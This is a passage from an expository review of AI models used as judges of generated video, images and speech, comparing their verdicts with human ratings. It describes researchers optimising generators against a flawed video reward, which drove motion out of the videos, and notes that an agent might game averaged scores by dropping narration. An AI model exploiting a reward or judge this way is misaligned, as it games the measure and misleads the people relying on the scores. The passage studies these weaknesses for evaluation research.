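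The study also shows that a judge can correlate relatively well with human scores but rarely match them exactly. On realism, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best correlation of the existing judges but gave the same score as people on only 24.5% of clips (random guessing would give 20%). ByteDance's Seed-2.1-Lite had a slightly lower correlation (0.59) but matched on 38.5%. Human annotators in their last practice round gave identical scores 53% of the time and scores within one point of each other 92% of the time. A second reviewer and an expert also checked the final labels, which should therefore contain fewer errors than one annotator's scores.

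Ma and colleagues trained a small model on 12,000 similar clips, and it outperformed all 29 judges, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.78. The same pool of annotators labelled the training and test clips, so the model may have learned some of their habits. But its correlation with human ratings of physical realism also rose, from 0.18 to 0.35, on an outside benchmark of everyday physics.

Liang and colleagues' results for video with sound again differ between single outputs and whole generators. They cover nine qualities and two generators, Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3. On single clips, the Spearman correlations between the judge's scores and people's ranged from −0.04 to 0.35. Yet the judge's average scores put the same generator ahead as people's did on seven of the nine qualities, including video quality, where the correlation on single clips was near zero. With only two generators, guessing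 would get about half of the comparisons right, so seven of nine is weak evidence that the judge can rank them.

Both exceptions involve sound. People found Veo 3's sound better synchronised and slightly more pleasant, while the judge preferred Sora 2's on both counts. Synchformer, a specialised tool that measures whether sounds match visible events in time, correlated better with people's ratings of synchronisation than the judge did, at 0.22 and 0.29 for the two generators, compared with 0.16 and 0.05 for the judge.

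Low correlations on single clips may come from the human ratings rather than from errors by the judge. People gave both generators an average of about 4.4 out of 5 for video quality. When most clips get a 4 or a 5, the scores differ little, and much of that difference may come from inconsistency among the raters or in each rater's own scoring.

### Words and voice

Researchers can check the words of a spoken answer from a transcript, but it is harder to tell whether an audio-language model can judge the delivery.

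Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, gave four speech-producing models 20 sentences with detailed instructions on how to say them, such as stressing a particular word, sobbing or slowing down halfway through. Four people and two model judges rated the 80 recordings from 1 to 5. The average correlation with a person's ratings was 0.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.36 for GPT-4o-audio. The average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.60.

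Chiang and colleagues conclude that Gemini agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. But agreement between two people is too low a standard, as it was for the animation labels in the previous section. If the listeners' errors are independent, a judge that matched their shared opinion perfectly would correlate with each listener at about 0.77, the square root of the 0.60 correlation between two listeners. Gemini's 0.64 is good by that standard but leaves room for improvement. Gemini's rating also combined five responses, which removes some of its random error, while each person rated once.

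The scale combines wording and vocal style. A recording gets 1 if it does not follow the text at all, and 2 to 5 depending on how many of the style instructions it follows. Some of a judge's correlation with human raters can therefore come from detecting wrong words.

In a second task, each model acted out a dialogue between two characters without any instructions on tone. People agreed far less about the speaking style in this task, with a correlation of 0.25 between two raters. Both judges had slightly higher correlations with people, 0.32 for Gemini and 0.31 for GPT-4o-audio, but these are well below the ceiling, which is about 0.50 when calculated in the same way.

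The judges also rated whether each dialogue sounded like two real people. Human listeners rated real recordings as realistic 95% of the time and dialogues from GPT-4o-mini-audio 43% of the time. GPT-4o-audio rated the two almost equally, at 97% and 96%. Gemini rated dialogues from another model, Step-Audio, as realistic only 1% of the time, compared with 25% for people. Both judges rated the real recordings highest, as people did, but neither reliably identified which generated dialogues listeners would find realistic.

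In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) directly compared judgements of meaning and sound in spoken replies from dialogue models. The judge agreed with people more strongly and more consistently on a reply's meaning than on its acoustic quality. The team therefore used the judge's scores to train only the text that the model produces, and the model learns how to sound by imitating example recordings.

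*AudioJudge*, a 2025 study by Potsawee Manakul and colleagues, also treats the two separately. It combines one judge for the words, one for sound quality and one for delivery, and reports Spearman correlations of up to 0.91 with human preferences in ranking speech systems. This figure is not comparable with Gemini's 0.64, which comes from single recordings, and is little guide to how often the combined judge is right about one reply.

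### The cucumber

A judge can also be accurate about many details and miss the one that matters. *UniVBench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge built on ByteDance's Seed 1.6 model, which splits a video into shots and checks each for 21 aspects, including colour, camera movement and the subject's appearance. Experts labelled a random tenth of the data, and the judge agreed with them on nearly 85% of that sample.

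In one video from the benchmark, a person cuts a cucumber. The judge marked the cucumber's skin as too smooth because it lacked the wrinkles and white dots in the reference picture. The human evaluator reported that the knife was cutting in the wrong direction and could not have produced the slices on the board. Both observations are correct, but only the second error would strike most viewers as absurd. Wei and colleagues note that people ignored the subtle details.

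The long list of headings may contribute to the problem. The cut and the slices can each look acceptable separately, and the error appears only when the judge considers them together. The miss would also barely lower the agreement figure. If judge and expert agreed under 20 of the 21 headings and differed only on this one, their agreement on the video would be 95%. Wei and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often such misses occur.

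VibeVideoBench gives essential requirements more weight by marking each check as core or detail before anyone sees a video. But it marks 86% of checks as core, so the label does little to single out the few that a user would notice first. The rubrics also check what the user requested, and a request for a cooking video is unlikely to specify that the slices must match the cut.

### Rare defects and selected outputs

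Ordinary samples contain few examples of rare defects. If a defect occurs in 1% of outputs, a sample of 300 will contain about three cases, and there is a 5% chance that it contains none. A judge that misses all three loses one percentage point of agreement. At 90% agreement, the sampling error of a 300-item test is about 1.7 points, which is too large to distinguish this judge from one that always catches the defect. A company that used this judge to screen 100,000 outputs would pass about 1,000 defective ones. Measuring how often a judge misses a defect requires many examples of that defect, which usually means creating them on purpose.

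The results also apply only to outputs that nobody has selected or adjusted to raise the judge's score. In VibeVideoBench, two panels' scores for the same videos correlated at only 0.44 to 0.50. If a developer kept only videos that one panel scored two standard deviations above average, a second panel would score them only about one standard deviation above average. The rest of their apparent advantage would come from the first panel's preferences and errors.

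Training on a judge's score optimizes for that score much more strongly than picking the best of a batch, and it can produce outputs unlike any in the original sample. An agent rewarded with the average of five quality scores might learn to skip the narration and work on the picture instead, because silence lowers only one of the five. VibeVideoBench's agents were not rewarded this way, so its 73% agreement is not evidence of how well the same judges would perform on videos from an agent that was.

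## Controlled tests of image and video judges

In a controlled test, researchers change only one property of an output and have both the judge and people assess the two versions. The judge's verdict should change when people's verdicts do. The test shows whether the judge responds to that change, but not how often generators make such errors or whether natural cases resemble the artificial one.

A fair test also includes changes that should not affect the score. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) used a model to add one error to each generated image, such as a misspelt shop sign or a shadow that points towards the light. Human checkers separated harmful edits, which deserved a lower score, from harmless ones. When Gemini 3.1 Pro scored one image at a time without a rubric, its score changed after 54% of the harmful edits and 45% of the harmless ones, so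 the errors themselves may explain only about nine of the 54 percentage points.

The same caution applies to pairwise judging, which Khan and colleagues recommend. When four judges scored images one at a time on set criteria, 33% to 47% of harmful edits left the score unchanged. When the judges compared the edited image with the original on such criteria, they failed to choose the original in only 18% to 26% of cases. But they also chose the original in 81% to 89% of cases where the edit was harmless. Some of the apparent advantage of pairwise judging may therefore be a general preference for the unedited image.

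### The motion ladder

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* to test whether judges notice when an edit loses the original motion. In video editing, a model changes an existing clip according to an instruction. If the instruction is to change a walking man's clothes, the man should keep walking.

Li and colleagues made three degraded copies of each of 120 edited clips from VE-Bench, a public collection with human quality ratings. One copy shows every second frame twice, another shows every fourth frame four times, and the last shows the first frame for the whole clip. All three are as long as the original and contain only its frames. The team calls the series a motion ladder.

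They scored all four versions with several reward models and counted how often a degraded copy scored highest, which they call the capture rate. Random scores would give a capture rate of 75%, because three of the four versions are degraded.

| Reward | Capture rate | Original scores above the every-second-frame copy | Original scores above the frozen copy | Correlation with human ratings of the originals |
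| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composite | 97% | 6% | 1% | 0.55 |
| VideoReward, motion-quality head | 98% | 11% | 7% | 0.09 |
| VideoScore | 80% | 58% | 50% | 0.18 |
| VideoReward, overall | 76% | 35% | 43% | 0.46 |
| The team's motion-aware reward | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |

The composite measures how well the clip follows the instruction, preserves the source and stays consistent over time. VideoReward is a trained model with separate outputs, or heads, for different qualities. The composite and VideoReward's motion-quality head clearly favour clips with less motion. The overall scores of VideoScore and VideoReward have capture rates close to the random rate of 75%, so they are better described as insensitive to the loss of motion than as strongly biased towards it.

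People had no such difficulty when 25 raters compared pairs of clips made from 30 source videos. They preferred the original to the every-second-frame copy in 96% of votes and to the every-fourth-frame copy in 98%. These figures exclude votes of "about the same", but raters can't have chosen that answer often, because the published confidence intervals are about as narrow as a full set of votes would give.

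An ordinary comparison with human raters would not have revealed the composite's preference for deliberately slowed copies. On unaltered edits, its correlation with human ratings is 0.55, almost as high as the repaired reward's 0.57. Those edits included no such copies, so this preference had little chance to lower the correlation.

### Why stillness scores well

Measures of temporal consistency penalise flicker and distortion between neighbouring frames, and a frozen picture has neither. One of the measures that Li and colleagues tested estimates how things move from one frame to the next, shifts the picture accordingly and calculates the remaining mismatch. This mismatch averaged 33.20 for the originals, 23.39 and 16.08 for the two partly slowed copies, and 0.03 for the frozen one.

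Another measure compares the visual features of frames. Its average similarity rose from 0.869 for the originals to 0.919 for the every-second-frame copies and 1.000 for the frozen ones. In an every-second-frame copy, about half of neighbouring pairs are identical, with a similarity of 1, and the others skip a frame of the original. If the measure averages over neighbouring pairs, the pairs that skip a frame must average about 0.838 to produce the overall 0.919. That is lower than the originals' 0.869, as one would expect from jerkier motion, but the identical pairs raise the overall average above the originals'.

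Removing the composite's temporal term lowered its capture rate from 97% to 62% on VE-Bench, and from 100% to 83% on edits from another model, UniVideo. The 62% is below the random rate and the 83% is above it, so the remaining terms do not consistently favor stillness.

Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 score UniVideo edits from 1 to 7. It gave the frozen copies by far the lowest average, 3.71, but the originals averaged 5.29, the every-second-frame copies 5.38 and the every-fourth-frame copies 5.29. Frame sampling could explain why these three scores are so close. If software passed on only every twelfth frame, starting with the first, the judge would receive the same input for the originals and both partly slowed copies, because those frames are identical in all three.

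*IsoVRBench* (2026) tested eleven video reward models with held and shuffled frames, and its results suggest that sampling is only part of the problem. On held frames, VideoReward's accuracy rose 24.6 points, to 82.3%, between four frames and its best frame count. Across all eleven models, however, going from four frames to the maximum added only 4.4 points on held frames and 1.5 on shuffled ones. Training on altered pairs improved accuracy on shuffled clips much more, to 84.9% and 89.5%.

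Some current general-purpose models use frame order. In *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026), shuffling 16 frames lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Gemma-4-31B by about 10 points on questions about geometry and physics in video.

Judges still catch errors visible in a single frame far more often than errors that show only across frames. *Ego2Act* (2026) tested a judge on altered versions of 30 real recordings of people handling objects. The judge caught 55% of single-frame errors, such as a duplicated object, but only 7% to 10% of errors across frames, such as a cut that removes 1.5 seconds. It deducted no physics points from the unedited copies, so its problem was missed errors rather than false alarms. In a similar test by Diao and colleagues, judges noticed broken pictures but not sound that played late.

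### Optimising against the composite

Li and colleagues then optimised videos for the composite score, at first without changing the generator. They adjusted the random noise from which it produces a video, in small steps that raised the score. The first 40 steps matched the video's appearance to a reference edit. For the next 80, they capped the credit for appearance so that only the temporal term could raise the score.

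Motion fell by 55% during those 80 steps, while a measure of how well the video matches the instruction rose from 0.61 to 0.72. The model judge's scores did not reflect the lost motion. The test steers the search towards this flaw, so it shows that the flaw can be exploited but not how often this would happen in ordinary training.

In the second experiment, which is closer to ordinary training, Li and colleagues fine-tuned UniVideo with the composite as its reward. Motion fell by 28% over all videos and by 61% on videos whose initial edits had real motion. Their significance test implies that the 61% figure is based on only six videos.

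The result also depends on the generator. Training a different one, CogVideoX-2b, on the composite increased motion by 19% across eight videos. A reward based on VideoScore reduced its motion by 42%, and one based on the mismatch between frames reduced it by 88%. The team found no comparable loss of motion when they picked the highest-scoring of several ordinary UniVideo outputs, but none of those outputs resembled the deliberately slowed copies.

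Other teams have also seen generators start to produce videos with less motion. In *Reward-Forcing* (2026), scoring randomly chosen frames with a reward model built for single images cut the measured degree of motion by more than 10 percentage points. Such a model scores texture and the match to the text, but has no information about what happens between frames. In *CoRe* (2026), a measure of motion in generated videos fell from 68.1 to 56.9 when training pushed the generator towards a fixed target score.

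### Repairing the reward

Li and colleagues built their own reward from Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model they had already trained on human ratings of edits. They first checked whether its internal features contained the information needed to detect lost motion. A simple classifier trained on those features told originals from frozen copies with 96.2% accuracy, but was only 52.9% accurate on either kind of partly slowed copy, which is close to guessing. More training on ladder pairs did not help with mild slowing, and the model still preferred the original to the every-second-frame copy only 47% of the time.

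They therefore gave the model a second input, the differences between consecutive frames. For frames x(t) and x(t+1), this input is tanh(x(t+1) − x(t)) for each pixel and colour. The tanh function compresses large differences so that they cannot dominate. When a frame repeats, the difference is exactly zero, which gives the model direct evidence of the repetition.

The training pairs set each original against negative examples, some of which came from the motion ladder. These alone could teach the model that more motion is always better, so the team added clips with fake motion, made by randomly shifting every frame by up to six pixels and rotating it by up to two degrees. These clips change a lot between frames but have no coherent movement. The training also kept the new scores in line with the old reward's on ordinary edits.

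Removing one component at a time shows what each contributes. Without frame differences, detection of the mildest slowing returned to 47%. Without the fake-motion examples, the model rejected jittered clips only 53% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model. Without the link to the old reward, the correlation with human quality ratings fell from 0.57 to 0.40.

The finished reward never ranked a degraded copy first on the VE-Bench ladder, although its training included no edits from the ladder's editing models. When Li and colleagues used it for fine-tuning, motion increased by only 1% on UniVideo's moving videos and 9% on CogVideoX-2b.

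A model that receives frame differences can easily detect exact repetition, so alterations absent from its training are a harder test. The reward was higher for the original clip in 91% of cases when the middle 40% was frozen, and in 95% when the clip was slowed fivefold with neighbouring frames blended so that none repeated exactly.

The reward did worse on coherent but wrong motion. The team animated the first frame of an edit with movement taken from an unrelated video. People preferred the original in every vote, but the reward scored the original higher in only 77% of the pairs.

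The reward also doesn't provide a pass mark for single videos. Some of the every-second-frame copies scored as high as 0.98. The reward can rank a slowed copy below its original, but someone with only the slowed copy could not tell from the score that it had lost motion.

### Informativeness bias

Image judges can also fail by giving more weight to the text than to the picture. Zou and colleagues found that the judges they tested lost little accuracy when they received no image. They traced much of this reliance on text to informativeness bias, a preference for more informative answers. An answer is more informative if it adds more explanations, facts or context to a minimal reply.

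In one of their examples, the question asks for a park's name, which isn't visible in the photo. One answer says so, while the other gives a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. People preferred the first answer, but the judge chose the second. Yet when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it correctly replied that the name could not be determined.

Zou and colleagues split pairs of answers by whether people preferred the more informative one. They define informativeness bias as the judge's accuracy on pairs where people did, minus its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the less informative answer. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.3% on the first group and 26.3% on the second, where random guessing would give 50%. Its informativeness bias was therefore 59.0 points.

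The benchmark's overall accuracy obscures this bias because the more informative answer was worse in only 32% of pairs. If it were worse in half of them, GPT-4o's accuracy would fall from 66.5% to about 56%. More informative answers also tend to be longer, which explains part of the bias. Among answers of similar length, the bias fell to 44.6 points.

GPT-4o was both a judge and the source of the labels for which answers were more informative. Its verdicts may share some errors with those labels, which would inflate its measured bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not supply the labels, still had a bias of 40.6 points.

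The small overall gain from including the image is harder to interpret. If the image corrects ten verdicts in 100 and makes nine others wrong, accuracy rises by only one point, though 19 verdicts changed. Zou and colleagues did find that the image helped more on pairs where the fuller answer was wrong, which is where the judge most needs it.

The proposed remedy is to have the judge correct both answers against the picture, merge the corrected versions and compare the original answers with the result. With this method, GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose to 75.8%. Its accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, so it still chose the worse answer in most of them.

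Judges differ widely in how much they use the picture. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) replaced the picture with a black image and measured what share of the available points each judge deducted. Gemini 3 Pro deducted 91% on average, Claude Opus 4.5 deducted 68% and GPT-5.1 only 19%. With an unrelated picture, Gemini and Claude each deducted about 96% and GPT-5.1 deducted 30%. GPT-5.1 also deducted only 21% when the question was missing, though it deducted all the available points when the question didn't match the answer.

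### Could the judge perceive the edit?

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, argue that auditors can misread tests based on small image edits. Suppose a bar in a chart stands at 40, and a written solution wrongly says 50. An auditor changes only the chart, raising the bar to 50. The solution is now right, so the judge's verdict should change. If it doesn't, the judge may be ignoring the picture, but it may also have failed to read the new height.

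They define two measures:

- The **verdict grounding score** is the share of verdicts that change after an edit that makes the false claim true, minus the share that change after a re-encoding that leaves the content alone.
- The **grounded-error detection rate** is how often the judge scores the correct solution above the one with the false claim, using the unedited image.

A judge's verdict can change in response to an edit only if the judge's reading of the image changes, so the grounding score cannot exceed the share of cases in which the reading changes.

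To link the two measures, Khanbayov and Kurban assume that only one attribute of the image, such as the bar's height, affects the verdict. They also assume that the judge never misreads the original as showing exactly the false value, and that the two solutions differ in no other way that affects the score. Let *a* be the share of original images that the judge reads correctly, *b* the share of edited images that it reads correctly, and *c* the share of verdicts that change when the image is re-encoded but not edited.

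The detection rate is then *a*, because the judge can tell the two solutions apart only when it reads the original correctly. On the original image, the judge always rejects the false claim. After the edit, it accepts the claim only if it reads the new value correctly, so its verdict changes in a share *b* of cases. The grounding score is therefore *b* − *c*, which can exceed the detection rate only if the edit makes the attribute easier to read. With *a* = 0.80, *b* = 0.50 and *c* = 0.04, the grounding score is 0.46, which is 0.34 below the detection rate. Missed edits account for 0.30 of that difference and unstable verdicts for the other 0.04.

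Across nine judges and four datasets, the grounding score was no higher than the detection rate in 35 of the 36 combinations. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge acted on about 54% of edits to attributes it could otherwise read. In six combinations, the grounding score was below 0.20 although the judge detected the false claim more than half the time. An auditor who rejected judges with scores that low would, in those cases, have discarded judges that do use the image. The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-Vision on a set of science questions, with a grounding score of 0 and a detection rate of 100%.

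That case is less clear than it looks because it rests on 22 items. Khanbayov and Kurban also report that on this dataset the cut-off between accepting and rejecting hides changes in the underlying score, so the edit may have changed the judge's score without moving it across the cut-off. Another result also weakens the perceptual explanation. If judges miss edits because the edits are hard to see, they should miss large ones less often, but three of the four judges tested with chart edits of different sizes showed no such pattern.

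The bound holds whether the model missed the edit or registered it and relied on the text anyway. "Reading" here means the value that the verdict uses, which can stay the same in both cases. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, found signs that small models registered image evidence but relied on the text when filling in missing words. One photo shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, and the sentence to complete is "Some women are playing __ on the beach." In cases where Gemma 3 4B kept a wrong word suggested by the text, it still recognised the evidence for the right word 92.9% of the time when asked directly. But it correctly rejected misleading alternatives, such as the women playing volleyball, only 16.1% of the time.

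The perceptibility argument applies mainly to verdicts that stay the same after a subtle edit, including some of the failures that Khan and colleagues counted. It does not overturn the finding of informativeness bias, because Zou and colleagues removed the whole image, which no model that uses the image could overlook, and their judges often answered the question correctly when asked directly. It also does not explain why the composite video reward rises as motion disappears.

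In those cases, auditors should report the detection rate alongside the grounding score. Measuring the detection rate requires no image editing, only a false claim in the text. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) creates such claims by changing a count, colour or other visible detail in a correct answer, and uses the altered answers to train judges.

### How far perception limits current models

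Most of the image judges in these experiments are no longer the strongest available. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly. Their chance of answering every variant in a group correctly on all four attempts averaged 85.8%.

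Most of the remaining errors are visual. Another model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to perception, most often misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which uses different tasks, attributes 53% of 8,573 failures to perception.

A judge that misreads a frame is unlikely to correct the error by reasoning longer. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its reliability on groups of mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on visual groups it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

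These results overstate how often current models misread ordinary pictures, because the team kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Individual people answered 90.8% of the starting questions in the final set correctly, fewer than the best models did. But in the larger pool of candidate questions, people were most accurate on the visual ones, where models were least accurate, so a human check is most useful for the visual part of a judge's work.

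Even a judge with a low error rate is likely to make a mistake somewhere when it has many details to check. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the study, answered 97.8% of single questions correctly. If a judge were that accurate on each of the roughly 54 checks for a VibeVideoBench video, and its errors were independent, it would get every check right on only about 30% of videos.

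## Controlled tests of speech judges

Speech carries information that an ordinary transcript leaves out. Loudness, pace and tone can signal anger or calm, and a voice suggests the speaker's age and gender. Emphasis can change what a sentence means. In "I ordered the red one", stress on "red" corrects the colour, and stress on "I" corrects who placed the order. If someone asks for a sad reading of a letter, a cheerful reading doesn't meet the request, even if it includes every word. To test whether a judge responds to delivery, researchers keep the words fixed and change the voice, or change the words and keep the manner of speaking.

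### Falling back on the words

A judge can receive a recording and still base its verdict mainly on the words. Some audio-language models use encoders first trained for speech recognition, where little besides the words matters.

Judges that rely on the words often lose little accuracy, because words and voice tend to agree. *StanceBench* (Wang, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people, mostly actors, improvising roles such as an empathetic or a callous speaker. When one speaker of each kind was picked at random, the open model Qwen2.5-Omni scored the empathetic one higher on empathy 85% of the time with the audio and 82% with only a transcript. For honest and manipulative speakers, the figure fell from 71% with the audio to 63% without it. The transcript alone worked better than the audio for judging whether a speaker stayed calm in a conflict.

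Judging speech by its words fails when the words and the voice conflict. In *SpeakerSleuth* (2026), judges had to decide whether one speaker's voice stayed the same throughout a dialogue. When they also received the other speakers' lines as text, they tended to call the voice consistent if the dialogue read smoothly, and missed even obvious switches between a male and a female voice.

Other text in the prompt can also override the recording. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, gave six judges recordings of acted emotions. Gemini 3 Flash identified 47% of the emotions from the recording alone. When the prompt added a written description that gave a wrong emotion as a classifier's result, its accuracy fell to 10%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight emotions. Wrong language labels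 had little effect on four of the judges, which still named the right language at least 97% of the time.

Park and colleagues conclude that judges copy a label when they cannot check it against the audio. However, the description in one of their tests included a transcript, which reveals the language, and Gemini 3 Flash rejected every wrong language label even without the recording. Another test supports the conclusion better because it supplied only the recording and a wrong label. In that test, Gemini followed none of the wrong language labels but 58% to 85% of the wrong emotion labels, depending on where the label appeared in the prompt.

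### Five vocal traits

*PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests speech judges on 5,175 pairs of human recordings. Each pair comes with an instruction about style (such as whispering), speaking rate, emphasis on a particular word, or the speaker's age or gender. The judge picks the recording that follows the instruction better or declares a tie, which is correct when both recordings follow it or neither does.

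Six people rated 250 of the pairs and averaged 79.2% accuracy. The best of five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 61.5%, and GPT-4o Audio averaged 46.4%. All five models date from 2025 or earlier. On speaking rate, where no pair was a tie, Gemini scored 88.9% and people scored 91.0%. For the other traits, the table lists ties separately from pairs in which one recording was better.

| Trait | One is better: people | One is better: Gemini | Tie: people | Tie: Gemini |
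| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Style | 86.0% | 79.0% | 85.3% | 18.0% |
| Emphasis | 95.3% | 82.3% | 76.0% | 19.3% |
| Age | 66.7% | 77.5% | 38.7% | 35.5% |
| Gender | 86.0% | 84.9% | 75.3% | 43.4% |

When one recording was better, Gemini trailed people by less than three percentage points on average across these four traits, but on ties it trailed them by about 40 points. GPT-4o Audio recognised only 3.8% of the ties on style. If a user asks for a whisper and both recordings are at normal volume, such a judge will usually name a winner instead of calling a tie.

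Jeon and colleagues also compared pairs in which both speakers read the same sentence with pairs in which they read different ones. When judging style, Gemini was 83.8% accurate with the same sentence and 36.6% accurate with different sentences, while people were 86.0% and 85.3% accurate. The researchers conclude that models rely heavily on the words when they judge style.

Ties may account for much of that drop. The published scores imply that a quarter of the style pairs used the same sentence. On style, the specialised judge SpeechJudge got only 1.7% of ties right but 65.6% of same-sentence pairs, so at least 62% of the same-sentence pairs must not have been ties, compared with at most 46% of the others. If no same-sentence pair was a tie, Gemini's accuracy on pairs that weren't ties would be about 84% with the same sentence and 74% with different ones, a drop of 10 points instead of 47.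 The share of ties would barely affect people's scores, since they do equally well on ties and other pairs.

The pattern reverses for emphasis. Gemini scored 43.5% with the same sentence and 56.4% with different ones, and GPT-4o Audio scored 34.9% and 53.4%. One of the five models, Qwen2.5-Omni, did slightly worse with different sentences. Jeon and colleagues explain that with identical sentences, a judge has to detect a small change in the pitch, loudness or length of one word. Different sentences also differ in rhythm and intonation, which can make the contrast in emphasis easier to detect. A difference in the share of ties could also contribute here.

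### Newer models

Tests suggest that later models still have trouble with delivery. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, synthesised the same sentence in two emotions, such as anger and sadness, along with a spoken reply suited to each. When Gemini 3 Pro received one version and both replies, it chose the suitable reply only 65.3% of the time, even when instructed to attend to emotion. When it received both versions and had to match them with the replies, it succeeded 91.0% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in either task.

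The model could therefore often tell the two versions apart, but it made poor use of the emotion when it heard only one, which is what a judge normally receives. Matching is also easier, because recognising the emotion in either version is enough to match both. People found the single recordings hard too, with a median score of 63% among eight listeners.

Miller and colleagues then tested the steps separately. They looked at cases where Gemini 3 Pro could name the emotion in the recording and also choose the right reply when told the emotion in writing. In 26% of these cases, it still chose the wrong reply when it had to do both at once. GPT-4o more often failed to identify the emotion.

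Longer conversations were much harder for the judges than for people. In each conversation, an assistant fails twice, the user becomes frustrated after one of the failures, and the right reply addresses that failure. The two versions of a conversation use the same words, so only the user's voice shows when the frustration starts. Five listeners had a median score of 90%, but no judge scored above 54.5% when it heard one version.

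*REAL* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on pairs of synthetic recordings in Chinese. The model agreed with people on 79.8% of pairs with fairly obvious differences and 67.3% of pairs with subtle differences in delivery. Ten annotators judged each subtle pair, and the researchers kept only those on which at least seven agreed. On the pairs they kept, the average annotator therefore agreed with the majority at least 70% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority.

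Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Naturalness*, tested four audio-language judges, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 860 recordings built using ten kinds of deliberate error. For example, they moved the stress in "harvest" to the wrong syllable and had a cheerful voice report a dog's death. The judges mainly detected errors within words, and what they detected depended on the prompt. The three linguists who labelled the recordings also agreed more on misplaced stress within a word than on intonation or expressiveness, so the judges' difficulty with the latter two may partly reflect less certain labels.

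*Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) found a similar difference between accent and emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement (kappa) with the majority of three annotators was 0.74 for accent and 0.46 for emotion. Specialised classifiers did slightly better on both. Lin and colleagues measured volume with a loudness meter and speed in words per minute instead of using a judge. Other researchers have tried to calibrate judges by giving them such acoustic measurements.

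### Louder, richer and happier speech

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) audited six speech judges by changing one property of a recording at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three models trained to evaluate speech can compare two recordings, while the sixth judge only gives scores.

For loudness, the team raised or lowered the volume of 80 synthetic recordings by 3 or 6 decibels. A 6-decibel increase doubles the height of the sound wave without changing its shape. For richer wording, they used 149 Wikipedia sentences and simplified versions with the same meaning, such as "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide." The same synthetic voice read both versions. For emotional delivery, they used recordings of ten people each reading 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices. They matched the loudness of these recordings and trimmed the silence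 at both ends.

Fifteen listeners compared a small sample of the pairs for naturalness and speech quality. In the table, a preference of 1 means the first kind of recording always won, and 0.5 means no preference overall. Each tie counts as half a win.

| Comparison | Listeners (95% interval) | Average of five judges | Range across judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 decibels louder vs original level | 0.612 (0.548–0.671) | 0.578 | 0.541–0.616 |
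| Richer vs simpler wording | 0.547 (0.464–0.627) | 0.707 | 0.570–0.846 |
| Happy vs neutral | 0.407 (0.326–0.488) | 0.531 | 0.470–0.598 |
| Sad vs neutral | 0.217 (0.129–0.320) | 0.403 | 0.328–0.555 |

**Loudness.** Listeners and judges both preferred the louder copy of a recording. Comparing judges with human raters would not reveal this shared bias, yet a developer could use it to raise a system's rank by turning up the volume. Setting all recordings to the same level before judging removes the advantage. *TontaubeV1* (2026) did this when using Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare its text-to-speech system with competitors. It also balanced the order of the recordings, but states that nobody had validated its exact procedure against human judgements.

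**Richer wording.** Every judge preferred the recording with richer wording, while listeners had no clear preference. Four of the five judges' preferences were above the listeners' 95% interval. The richer recordings were also longer, so Huo and colleagues tested length separately by padding the simpler recording with silence to match the richer one's length and, in another test, repeating its speech. Neither altered version beat the original simple recording, with average preferences of 0.41 and 0.46. The richer recording still beat the padded one, at 0.70.

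Length therefore does not explain the judges' average preference for richer speech. It may explain part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias, since that judge's preference fell from 0.664 to 0.544 once the durations matched. Instructing Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length and position changed its preference only from 0.701 to 0.695.

The result resembles the informativeness bias of image judges, which favour answers with more detail, but these judges were supposed to rate the sound of the speech. A comparison of two voices should use the same text for both, so that differences in content don't affect the ratings.

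**Emotional delivery.** Listeners leaned towards the neutral recording over the happy one, while the judges on average leaned slightly towards the happy one. Three judges significantly favoured happy speech, and the other two leaned towards neutral. The listeners' lean is uncertain, because its interval lies below 0.5 but it was not significant in the test that Huo and colleagues used. Listeners and most of the judges marked down sad speech, listeners more strongly.

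A judge can be wrong to mark down sad speech even when listeners agree with it. A user who asked for a sad reading would want slow, subdued speech, but the listeners answered a general question about naturalness and quality, so their preference is a poor guide to what that user wanted.

The 449 valid listener judgements cover only 60 pairs (12 for loudness, 18 for wording and 15 for each of the two emotions). All the speech is in English. The gap between judges and listeners on richer wording is large enough to be fairly convincing, but the opposite preferences on happy speech need a larger test.

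### Small differences in pairs and scores

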